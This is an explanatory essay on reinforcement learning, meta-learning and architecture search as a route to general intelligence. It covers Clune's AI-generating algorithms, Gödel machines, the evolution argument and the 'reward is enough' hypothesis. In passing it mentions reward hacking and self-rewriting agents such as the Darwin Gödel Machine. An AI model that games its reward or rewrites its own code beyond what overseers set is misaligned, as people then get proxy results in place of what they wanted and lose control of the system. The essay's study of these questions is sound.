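# Reinforcement learning, meta-learning and architecture search as a combined route to general intelligence

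## Three kinds of search and how they fit together

Reinforcement learning, meta-learning and neural architecture search are branches of machine learning in which a computer finds by trial what an engineer would otherwise work out by hand. All three now operate on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, or weights. Reinforcement learning (RL) searches for weights that make a network behave well. Meta-learning searches for a good procedure for finding those weights, and neural architecture search (NAS) searches for a good network structure. Some researchers expect combining the three to lead to general intelligence, with automated search doing most of the design work that people do now.

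"General intelligence" here means competence across most of the tasks that people can do, including the ability to learn new ones. This is a working definition, since researchers define the term differently. Some count the range of things a system already does well, while others care mainly about how quickly it learns a new task. Still others start from reward. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call the goal of maximising reward simple, yet "general enough to capture many aspects of intelligence". A system could do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

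### Reinforcement learning

An agent is a program that makes decisions, and its environment is whatever surrounds it and responds to those decisions. Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic cycle: the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and uses that number to adjust its behaviour. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In deep RL a neural network with weights θ computes the policy, written π_θ(u|s), the probability of taking action u in state s. (Most papers write *a* for an action; the letter u leaves *a* free for architectures.)

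*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game in which each race is an episode. The state is the track as shown on the screen, perhaps with the car's speed and the time since the start. The actions are steering, choosing a speed and braking. The reward is 1 for reaching the finish and 0 at every other moment.

What the agent tries to maximise is the discounted return of an episode,

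$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a finish at step 100 is worth about 0.37 and a finish at step 200 about 0.13. A fast driver therefore earns more than a slow one, although the reward itself makes no mention of speed. Since the policy and the environment may both involve chance, the quantity to maximise is the average of G over many episodes, the expected return J(θ).

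The natural way to improve the weights would be to compute the slope of J with respect to θ and take a small step uphill. But J depends on the environment, and the agent usually does not know how the environment works, so it cannot differentiate through it. Policy-gradient methods get round the difficulty. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own transition probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms, which do not depend on θ, drop out of the slope. What remains is an update that needs only the agent's own network:

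$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid s_t).$$

The agent plays an episode. For each action it took, the algorithm finds the change in the weights that would have made that action more probable, then moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the return and scaled by the learning rate α. Over many episodes, actions from good races gain probability at the expense of actions from bad ones.

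Under this formula, if the car never reaches the finish, G is zero and the weights do not change, so an untrained agent may learn nothing for a very long time. A designer can add rewards for intermediate goals, and Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) note in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* that such choices can determine whether training succeeds. The agent also produces its own training data, so every change in the policy changes what the agent sees next, and a learning rate that suits the start of training may not suit the end.

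The policy-gradient step is one example of an update rule, a procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes in its weights. Another is Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the return that will follow each action and then picks the action with the highest prediction. People devised these rules over decades of theory and experiment. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that many RL algorithms are adapted from methods for other kinds of learning and suit RL imperfectly, which is one reason to search for better rules automatically.

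### Meta-learning

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", means training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones better. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, describe it as two nested algorithms. The inner algorithm learns a single task. The outer algorithm changes the inner one so that what the inner one learns scores higher on an outer objective, such as accuracy on new data or speed of learning. When the tasks are RL problems, this is called meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL).

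Hoppmann and Scholz turn their racing game into a meta-RL problem by varying how slippery the track is. In the inner loop, an agent learns to drive on one track over a number of races, a stretch of experience that Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call a trial or lifetime. The outer loop repeatedly draws a track, runs the inner loop on it, measures how well the resulting driver performs, and adjusts how the inner loop learns. Hospedales and colleagues point out that the inner loop works under settings chosen by the outer loop and cannot change them while it runs.

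One way to choose adjustments in the outer loop is to compute a meta-gradient, which is the slope of later performance with respect to a setting of the update rule. The setting affects the weights after each learning step, the weights affect behaviour, and behaviour affects the return. Following this chain of derivatives backwards through the learning steps gives the slope. Other outer loops instead use evolution, keeping the variants that do well, or an ordinary RL algorithm.

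Hospedales and colleagues warn that researchers have used the term "meta-learning" inconsistently, and that on a broad reading even trying random learning rates and keeping the best would count. They reserve the term for methods that optimise the inner algorithm directly against an explicit outer objective. Some architecture search also fits this definition, so the border between the two fields is partly a matter of convention.

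Beck and colleagues identify two drawbacks of meta-learning. The outer loop needs far more data than ordinary training because it trains an entire learning algorithm, and the resulting algorithm fits the tasks it was trained on and may do worse on others. Meta-learning still makes sense where the need to adapt comes up often. Their example is a household robot that has to find its way around each new customer's kitchen, where random exploration would be slow and possibly dangerous.

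### Neural architecture search

The architecture of a network is its layers, operations and connections. Ordinary training changes the weights but not the architecture. The most important architecture at present is the transformer. It processes a sequence, such as the words of a text, through layers in which each position draws on information from other positions, weighted according to the content. A large language model (LLM) is a large network, nearly always a transformer, that learns to predict text and is then usually trained further with RL.

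People designed the transformer, whereas neural architecture search (NAS) is the attempt to find good architectures automatically. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides any NAS method into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance.

The search space is the set of designs that the search can reach. In many popular spaces, the search designs only a small block, called a cell, and the network is built from copies of that cell stacked in a fixed pattern. White, Safari and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural Architecture Search* that one such space, with seven nodes to a cell and three possible operations at each, contains 423,624 architectures, and that another contains about 10^35. However large a cell-based space is, every design in it shares the outer skeleton that a person chose. A space narrowed by sensible human decisions is faster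 to search than a wide one, but it is unlikely to contain a surprising design.

The search strategy determines which candidate to try next. An evolutionary strategy copies a promising architecture with a small change, such as an extra layer, and keeps the copy if it does well. An RL strategy treats building a network as an action and the finished network's accuracy as the reward, so RL can run the search as well as be improved by it.

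Finally, each candidate needs a score. The straightforward method is to train it fully and test it on data held back from training, but the computation this takes limits how many candidates researchers can examine. They therefore use estimates that take less computation, for example by extrapolating from the early part of a training run. White and colleagues add that the three-part division does not fit "one-shot" methods, which train many candidates together with shared weights and so combine searching and scoring in a single process.

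### The nested problem

The three searches fit inside one another. In symbols, the combined problem is

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A},\ \eta}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T),\ \theta_0}\Big[\, J_T\big(a,\ \theta_N(a, \eta, T)\big) \Big].$$

In words, the goal is to choose an architecture and an update rule so that the weights the rule produces in that architecture earn the highest expected return, averaged over tasks. The terms are easiest to understand from the inside out.

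- θ_N(a, η, T) is the set of weights that the agent ends up with. It begins with random weights θ_0 in a network of architecture *a*, gathers experience in task T, and applies the update rule η a total of N times. This is the inner loop.
- J_T is the expected discounted return that a network with those weights earns in task T. The reward enters the formula here.
- The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over tasks drawn from the distribution p(T), and over random starting weights.
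- The maximum ranges over every architecture in the search space 𝒜 and every update rule that η can express. This is the outer search.

The η part of the formula comes from Oh and colleagues, who look for the update rule with the highest expected return at the end of an agent's lifetime. White and colleagues have a similar nested formula for architectures alone, but its inner result is the best possible weights for each architecture. That simplification would not work here, because if training always arrived at the best possible weights, all update rules would be equally good and there would be no reason to search for η.

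In ordinary RL a human fixes everything except θ. A person chooses the architecture or, more often, follows the field's conventions. Parker-Holder and colleagues found in 2022 that RL researchers had paid very little attention to architecture, and commonly used either a plain network of two or three hidden layers or an image-processing network taken from earlier game-playing agents. A person also picks and tunes a published update rule, builds the tasks and writes the reward. Architecture search automates the choice of *a* and meta-learning automates the choice of η, but people normally still choose p(T) and the reward. They also limit the search by deciding what 𝒜 contains and what form η may take. Beck and colleagues point out that meta-RL moves human effort from designing algorithms to designing training environments and the form of what is learned. Jeff Clune's proposal for AI-generating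 algorithms (AI-GAs) would automate the creation of environments as well.

What the agent learns also depends heavily on p(T). An agent can score well on average over the tasks in that distribution and still fail completely on some of them. If the distribution contains only slippery racetracks, the agent will at best learn to adapt its driving to different tracks. For the result to count as general intelligence in the sense above, p(T) would have to resemble the range of things people do, or the learned ability would have to carry over to tasks well outside it.

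One also cannot solve for *a* and η separately and then combine the answers. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem, in which a fair test of an architecture requires sensible training settings, but which settings are sensible depends on the architecture. Searching for both at once avoids this problem but multiplies the work. Testing a hundred architectures, each with a hundred update rules on ten tasks, would take 100,000 complete training runs, even with only one run per combination. A reliable score takes several, because the same RL set-up can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

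### Adapting in memory and learning a reusable rule

Meta-learning can produce two different things. One is an agent that adapts through its memory. The outer loop trains a single network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. After training, the weights are fixed and only the memory changes. If the car slides at the first corner of an unfamiliar track, the network stores this in its memory and brakes earlier at the second. In the formula, the fixed weights now correspond to η, the learning procedure, and the memory corresponds to θ. In-context learning in LLMs is the same type of adaptation, since the model uses its input to improve at a task without changing its weights.

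The other product is a reusable update rule, which trains new agents by changing their weights, much as the policy-gradient step does. The rule that Oh and colleagues learned takes in the reward, the probability of the chosen action, the agent's own predictions and a few similar quantities. It never receives the screen image or the list of possible actions, so it can train agents in environments that look nothing alike. *GREMLIN* (2026) is a more recent example. Its outer loop improved a rule while 32 agents at a time learned with it, each for a lifetime of between 100,000 and one million steps. The frozen rule then trained fresh agents for four million steps, well beyond any lifetime used to develop it. The outer loop consumed 224.8 million steps, as much experience as training 56 of those fresh agents, so a rule of this kind must be used a good deal before it saves more experience than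 was spent learning it.

This difference matters for combining meta-learning with architecture search. Oh and colleagues observe that memory-based methods do not clearly separate the agent from the algorithm, and that what they learn is therefore specific to one agent architecture. If the architecture changes, the outer loop has to start again. A reusable update rule can in principle be applied to a new network unchanged, so a search could try many architectures with the same rule. The two approaches also need different tests. Researchers usually measure an agent that adapts in memory by its return within the first few episodes of a new task, but they may need thousands of episodes to tell whether an update rule works.

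## The case for searching for everything

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed automating nearly all the design choices that people make in ordinary RL, including the choice of training tasks. He called the result an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), a process that starts from simple ingredients and learns how to produce general AI. He defined general AI only roughly, as a system at least as smart as a human.

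### The manual path and the three pillars

Clune contrasted this proposal with what he called the manual path, which he thought most machine-learning researchers were following without saying so. In its first phase, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time. In the second, somebody works out how to put them together. Most papers belong to the first phase, introducing or refining a single part such as a form of memory, a method of exploration or an optimiser (the procedure that turns an error signal into changes in the weights). Clune listed nearly 60 candidate parts and called the list very partial.

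He found the second phase just as daunting. Parts can combine in many ways, and a part that works well with some may fail with others. When a machine made of dozens or hundreds of learned modules misbehaves, engineers may be unable to tell which module is at fault. The successful combinations he knew of had around six to thirteen parts. He also doubted that research as usually organised could do the job, since it rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year, while putting the parts together might need a project like the Apollo programme.

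An AI-GA would learn these parts instead. Clune divided the work into three "pillars": meta-learning the architectures, meta-learning the learning algorithms, and generating the training environments. In the notation of the nested problem, these are searches over *a*, η and the task distribution p(T), respectively.

The plan needs generated environments because meta-learning alone would leave people to write all the tasks. The order of the tasks also matters, and the best order depends on what the agent can already do. Agents that play against themselves automatically get a steadily stronger opponent. But Clune pointed out that no amount of playing Go will teach an agent to drive or write poetry, because the world around the players stays the same. He therefore wanted generators that could in principle produce any learning environment, a property he named "Darwin Complete". His group's POET,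 which invents obstacle courses for a simulated robot, was an early and much narrower example. Clune judged this pillar the hardest and least studied of the three, and he knew of no attempt to combine them.

Under the proposal, researchers would still choose the kind of artificial neuron, the method that drives the outer loop and a few organising principles, such as keeping a population of agents in each environment. Clune objected to the label "evolutionary approach" because meta-gradients or RL could drive the outer loop instead. He was betting that the choices left to researchers would be fewer, and easier to get right, than the parts they would have to design on the manual path.

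### Where reward enters

All three pillars depend on reward, although it is not itself a pillar. An environment generator has to produce both a simulated world and the reward that defines success in it. Agents learn from that reward in the inner loop, and the outer loop usually compares architectures and update rules by how much reward the resulting agents earn. The generator also needs a standard for telling useful environments from useless ones.

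Clune had no settled answer to what that standard should be. He thought it unrealistic to favour environments that make agents more intelligent, because there is no agreed measure of general intelligence and even a good measure would guide the search badly. He borrowed the example of trying to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. No bacterium can answer any of the questions, so they would all score the same and selection could not favour the more promising ones. A measure can also mislead. Rewarding engineers for heating food ever faster would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of radar research.

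He preferred an open-ended search, one that keeps adding new challenges and solutions without aiming at intelligence directly. One tentative rule was to reward an environment if agents trained elsewhere master it faster than untrained agents, and if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them to learn something. He expected none of his suggestions to simply work. The proposal would spare people from writing a reward for every task, but it would require a general rule for judging tasks, which nobody knew how to write.

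### Four arguments for the proposal

Clune's main reasons for thinking that this path could reach general AI first come down to four arguments:

1. Learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones once there was enough data and computation. Architectures and learning algorithms are mostly hand-made components. So learned ones will probably replace them as well.
2. Darwinian evolution, a simple and unintelligent process, produced the human mind. So a simple process can generate general intelligence, and this is the only approach that anyone knows can work.
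3. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and in the long run the winning methods are simple ones that can use a great deal of it. A search over architectures, update rules and environments can use almost any amount. So time is on the side of the search.
4. The manual path requires people to find dozens or hundreds of parts and then combine them. A search requires people to find only the ingredients that get it going, which are probably fewer. So the search may be the easier project.

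Computer vision is Clune's clearest example of learned systems taking over from hand-designed ones. In the early decades researchers tried to program vision by hand, with poor results. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computation to train networks on the whole task, and these networks performed better and adapted to more kinds of problem. Clune thought architectures were going the same way, and in 2019 a network found by automated search held the record on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

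He drew on Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, for the argument about computation. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) recounts several similar episodes. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that researchers plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, so they build in human knowledge, which is the best way to improve a system in the short run. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, the built-in knowledge stops helping, and general methods overtake it. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and concludes that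 people should build in only "meta-methods" for discovering the world's complexity.

Clune thought it more likely than not that an AI-GA would come first, but he had "high uncertainty" and believed either path could win. He conceded that the manual path uses computation more efficiently, an advantage while computation is scarce, and he expected it to produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term. He argued that even a 1 to 5% chance of success would justify giving AI-GAs a matching share of research, although he also considered them the more dangerous path.

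### Schmidhuber's self-improving machines

The idea of learning how to learn is much older than Clune's paper. Jürgen Schmidhuber took it up in his 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. He argued that no small set of algorithms captures the essence of learning, so a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. Improving strategies is itself a problem, so the same reasoning applies again one level up. To avoid stopping at the first level, Schmidhuber proposed a self-referential system that could inspect and alter all its relevant parts, while a kind of evolutionary pressure kept the alterations sensible. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020), he recalls applying genetic programming, a method for evolving computer programs, to itself, so that it would evolve better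 ways of evolving programs. He admitted in the thesis that his experiments had produced no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers of the time were too weak to make one likely.

Without self-reference, an outer loop only moves the hand design up a level. As Kirsch and Schmidhuber note in *Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022), somebody still has to engineer the meta-learner. A system that can rewrite all of itself avoids this, but it can also ruin itself. In 1994 Schmidhuber proposed agents that justified their self-modifications with growing statistical evidence that reward was arriving faster, though this evidence could not guarantee that a change was the best one available.

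In *Gödel Machines* (2003) he demanded proof. A Gödel machine is a program with two parts. One acts in the environment and can be any ordinary RL algorithm, and the other searches for proofs. The starting code includes axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the utility to maximise. The utility is typically the expected sum of future rewards,

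$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\Big],$$

where s is the state of the machine, including its code, Env is the state of the environment, t is the present moment and T is the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the code and looks for a proof that one of them satisfies

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

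Once it has a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of the code, including the proof searcher.

This rule takes later rewrites into account, because a proof that rewriting now is better than continuing to search must consider the better rewrites that the search might find. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function. The proof also covers how the change affects all later self-improvements, so the machine needs no separate meta-levels.

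The proof requirement has kept the Gödel machine theoretical, partly for a logical reason. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine will have to skip some changes that would help. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, since people could not prove the value of those changes either.

The practical difficulty is greater. A proof can be easy in a simple world, such as one Schmidhuber imagines in which pressing a lever always brings a reward. A few steps of logic show that the machine should abandon a slow set-up procedure and start pressing. But for realistic AI systems, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), with Clune as a senior author, argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove a change will be beneficial without restrictive assumptions. For instance, an extra testing tool may help a programming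 agent in one set-up but confuse it in another. The result depends on how a trained network will behave, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that.

The search for proofs may also take impossibly long. Schmidhuber's guarantee of the search's speed ignores constant factors. If the right proof-generating program has l instructions, each drawn from a set of K, the constant can be as large as K^l. For a program of 50 instructions drawn from a set of ten, the constant can be up to 10^50. The machine could speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that doing so was worthwhile. The Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites itself, but it tests its changes on programming tasks instead of proving that they are worthwhile.

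### Has the trend reached learning itself?

The historical argument is stronger for what networks learn than for how they learn it. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-made ones, but the networks that learned them used convolution, a human-designed structure that applies the same small filter across the whole image. Sutton himself mentions that modern vision systems still build in convolution. In his other cases, too, researchers discarded their knowledge of chess or the vocal tract but kept search and learning algorithms that people had devised. Expecting learned algorithms to replace these, as learned features replaced hand-made edge detectors, extends the trend to a new kind of object.

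Search has not extended very far yet. Schmidhuber observed in 2020 that people had invented the most widely used learning algorithms, and Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most AI systems still had fixed architectures designed by humans. They trace the transformer back through years of human work on recurrent networks and attention. People also designed the optimisers in common use.

Clune could reply that the change is merely late. He wrote that architecture search takes a lot of computation, but so did training deep networks in 2010. Waiting may not be enough, however, because a search has to train at least one network to test an architecture or an update rule. When computation gets cheaper, researchers also train larger networks, so the number of full-sized designs they can test may not rise at all. Cheaper computation does help the search if the designs that perform best in small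 networks also perform best in large ones, but this is an additional assumption. Meanwhile, researchers can use extra computation on a hand-designed architecture simply by making it larger. Sutton's lesson therefore favours general methods over specialised ones, but not searched architectures over transformers.

LLMs also weaken the argument about combining parts, because they rely on far fewer kinds of component than the nearly 60 on Clune's list. Their success supports learning abilities that engineers once expected to build separately, and it counts against the claim that the manual path needs an enormous assembly project. It does not support searching over architectures, because people designed the transformer. Clune therefore gave his proposal too much credit when he wrote that if everything could be learned from a few basic principles, the result would look more like an AI-GA than like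 manual engineering, and would validate his approach. An AI-GA would also have its own assembly problem, because the chicken-and-egg problem of testing architectures and training settings would extend to environments.

### Does evolution show that intelligence is easy to find?

Evolution proves that a process without foresight can produce general intelligence. Clune must also assume that such a process can succeed with resources that people could gather. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine whether human intelligence was reasonably easy for evolution to reach.

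They compare two possibilities. In the first, small improvements lead all the way from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligence. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life does. However low the success rate, anyone able to ask how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is called an observation selection effect. If intelligence is as hard to evolve as in the second case, a computer search modelled on evolution might have to simulate a vast number of planets to produce it once.

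How much this objection matters depends on what people should infer from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are many observers. Easy evolution would produce about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so this principle all but rules out hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. The alternative, the Self-Sampling Assumption, is to reason as if you were a random draw from some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that class comes from a successful planet on either hypothesis, so the fact that humans evolved favours neither.

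Other facts about life on Earth can still count as evidence, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in the line that led to the observers, not that it evolved in octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use independently, and crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal was therefore probably not a rare accident. Shulman and Bostrom caution that the shared ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once, and that octopus or crow brains may work in ways that could never scale up to human level.

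The timing of evolution offers more evidence. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the whole period for which the Earth is habitable. The chance of completing all of them within time t is then proportional to t^n. Of the planets that succeed at some point in a habitable period T, the share that have succeeded by time t is therefore

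$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}.$$

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the planet will stay habitable for perhaps another 1.1 billion. If evolving intelligence takes seven hard steps, meaning very improbable events, then about 21% of the planets where it evolves would reach it at least this early. If it takes a hundred, the share is about one in three billion. Evolution on Earth is therefore unlikely to have needed a long series of lucky accidents. The model also implies, with high confidence, that at most one occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

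A handful of hard steps could still make intelligence extremely rare, and Brandon Carter argued from the same dates that it is. There is no obvious reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If evolution typically took much less time, we would expect to have appeared much earlier, so it probably takes much longer. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence excludes many, though not all, of the ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, and so should raise confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

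That supports AI in general more than it supports an AI-GA. Evolution already had a rich physical world to work in, whereas Clune's third pillar has to supply one. He acknowledged that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", but bet that researchers could identify what made it work and leave out the rest.

### Clune's position since 2019

Clune still expects this path to be the fastest. In May 2026, he announced on X that he had co-founded Recursive, a company to build AI that experiments on improving itself, and cited his 2019 paper for his prediction about the fastest path. A New York Times headline listed on his website describes a $4 billion effort.

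Clune's starting point has changed. In 2019 he imagined a process that would start from very little and learn mostly in simulated worlds, although he suggested that an environment generator could draw on the internet. His lecture slides now include new possibilities opened by foundation models, which are large pretrained networks such as LLMs. He has also become more critical of meta-learning. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, he and his co-authors object that people still have to design its search space and that it achieves only "first-order improvements", which do not improve the process that produces them. They turn instead to an LLM-based agent that edits its own program. The LLM stays frozen, so the search changes the code around the network but not the network's architecture or weights. They suggest that agents could also train new models, but leave that to future work.

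In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), again including Clune, also let the agent edit the procedure that proposes the edits, much as Schmidhuber had wanted in 1987. Improvements to that procedure carried over from one kind of task to another. People still set the tasks and the evaluation method, and the team does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

These systems cover much less than the three pillars. They also depend on the manual path, because people designed the architecture of the LLMs that carry out the search and wrote most of the text those LLMs learned from. Clune expected such hybrids in 2019 and predicted that it would often be hard to tell which path a project belonged to.

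## The case for reward and experience as the main driver

Clune's plan relies on three searches working together, but some RL researchers expect one learning agent, one reward and a rich world to be enough for general intelligence. They treat the agent's architecture as secondary. The best-known advocates are Richard Sutton and David Silver. Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind.

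### One reward, many abilities

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposed that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve a single purpose, maximising reward in the agent's environment. Its first example is a squirrel whose reward is freedom from hunger. To do well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. Another example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. It would benefit from understanding language, because conversations can reveal that a mess is coming, and from enough social skill to persuade children to make less mess.

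Silver and colleagues think an agent will develop abilities without a separate reward for each one, and that many different rewards would produce the same abilities. This is a stronger claim than saying that somebody could write a specific reward for almost any behaviour, such as a point for each grammatical sentence. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might learn to navigate, study the tides, persuade people to help and eventually start a company to collect them.

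If Silver and colleagues are right, nobody has to assemble intelligence from parts, because the abilities develop together in one agent. Their main example is Go. Earlier researchers had divided the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, used different methods for each, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, received its only reward after the last move, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings, learned to play safe when ahead, and mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the natural world.

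Silver and colleagues also explain general intelligence differently from meta-RL, replacing the distribution of tasks p(T) with one long life in one complicated environment. An animal that eats fruit meets new trees every day and may get injured or live through a drought, so it has to generalise all the time even though its life isn't divided into tasks.

Some knowledge has to be there from the start. A newborn gazelle, for example, must run from a lion before it can learn about lions. Evolution supplies this knowledge in animals and designers supply it in machines, so a searched architecture or a learned update rule could help here. But Silver and colleagues expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer and lives longer.

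### What reward could produce and what algorithms can reach

The hypothesis describes what an agent could do if it were very good at maximising reward, so it could be true even if no known algorithm could train such an agent. Silver and colleagues add a separate conjecture, that powerful RL agents in complex environments will in practice become generally intelligent. In the notation of the nested problem, the hypothesis is about networks with a high expected return J, and the conjecture is about whether training will produce weights θ_N that give such a return.

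The paper offers much less support for the conjecture. It gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and acknowledges that this depends on the learning algorithm and its inductive biases (the assumptions built into a learner, including its architecture). It therefore leaves open how to build the agent, and meta-learning and architecture search are two possible ways to find out.

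The pebble collector shows how far apart the two claims can be. Suppose it collects one pebble per step on a beach, but would collect none for 1,000 steps while founding a company. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying on the beach forever is worth 100 pebbles. To match that, the company would then have to bring in more than 23,000 pebbles per step, so even a perfect agent might stay on the beach. Silver and colleagues' definition also allows the agent to maximise average reward per step, which would make a much smaller company worthwhile. But then the agent has to work out which of its actions led to a reward thousands of steps later, and it may never discover that it could found a company by making small changes to a policy that works on the beach.

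LLMs also weaken the case for reward as the main driver of progress so far. Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that predicting data cannot be enough, because prediction alone does not tell an agent how to act and a dataset mostly teaches solutions it already contains. For example, recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would not show anyone how to build a nut harvester. Since then, LLMs have acquired a wide range of knowledge and skill from predicting text, usually before any RL. This does not refute the hypothesis that reward is sufficient, since reward could be sufficient without being necessary.

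### Objections to the hypothesis

Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state and action. A small example shows why. A car drives along road A and then road B. It may use the left or the right side, as long as it uses the same side on both. If the reward on each road depends only on the side the car is using there, the return for choosing side x on A and side y on B is

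$$V(x, y) = r_A(x) + \gamma\, r_B(y),$$

and it follows that

$$V(L,L) + V(R,R) = V(L,R) + V(R,L),$$

because both sides of the equation contain the same four rewards. The two consistent ways of driving therefore cannot both score higher than the two inconsistent ones.

One reply is to let the state record which side the car used on road A. The framework in *Reward is enough* already permits this, since what the environment returns, including the reward, may depend on the whole history. A more basic reply is that Silver and colleagues need only some rewards to produce intelligence. They distinguish their hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis", according to which rewards can express every goal. The proof therefore matters more to a designer who wants one particular behaviour than to somebody who wants a capable agent of any kind.

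Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, object to using a single number as the reward instead of a vector with a separate number for each aim. *Reward is enough* had already argued that a single number can be a weighted combination of several objectives. But weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose a kitchen robot has three routines. One scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, another scores 0 for cleanliness and 10 for quiet, and the third scores 4 for both. If the weights sum to 1, one of the lopsided routines always gets at least 5, while the balanced one gets 4.

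A designer could fix this by rewarding the robot at the end of the day with the lower of its two scores. A single number is then enough, provided the designer knows the right formula in advance. Keeping the scores separate would let people change the balance later without having to recover information lost in a combined score. So this objection, too, is stronger against reward as a way to specify what people want than against reward as a source of intelligence.

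A third criticism is that the hypothesis may be true but uninformative. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticized its defenders for repeating the claim instead of offering specific evidence. An agent in an empty room can collect all the reward there is without becoming intelligent. The hypothesis therefore needs an environment where intelligence increases reward, and there it is close to a truism that the most successful agents will be intelligent.

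Silver and colleagues reply that the details of the environment matter little, since human brains develop sophisticated abilities in any culture. But every human culture is extremely rich, so this does not show how rich a simulated world would have to be. The hypothesis does imply that researchers can do without a separate training signal for each ability, and the results in Go could have contradicted this. However, it gives little help with building the environment, which Clune considered the hardest part of his own plan.

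### From human data to experience

One way round that problem is to let agents learn in the real world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". They attribute the generality of today's LLMs to human data, but expect that data to matter less from now on. VentureBeat described the paper as conceptual and forward-looking, and it is best read as a forecast and a research agenda.

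"Welcome to the Era of Experience" adds two main ideas to the 2021 hypothesis that reward is enough for general intelligence. First, an agent should keep adapting over a long stream of experience, whereas a chatbot typically handles short, separate conversations. Second, its rewards should be grounded, meaning that they come from the effects of its actions in the world. If an expert grades a cake recipe just by reading it, the reward reflects what the expert expects. When the reward instead depends on how the baked cake tastes, an agent could discover a good recipe that the expert would have rejected.

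Grounded rewards can be slow and risky to collect, though. AlphaZero could finish a game and start another at once, but an agent that gives health advice might wait months to learn whether it helped, and its mistakes would affect real people. A measurable result can also be a poor substitute for what people want, which leads to reward hacking.

### Sutton's big world and the OaK architecture

Another reason Sutton wants agents to learn throughout their lives is what he calls the big world hypothesis. He and his former student Khurram Javed explain it in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate the world, and should keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is in.

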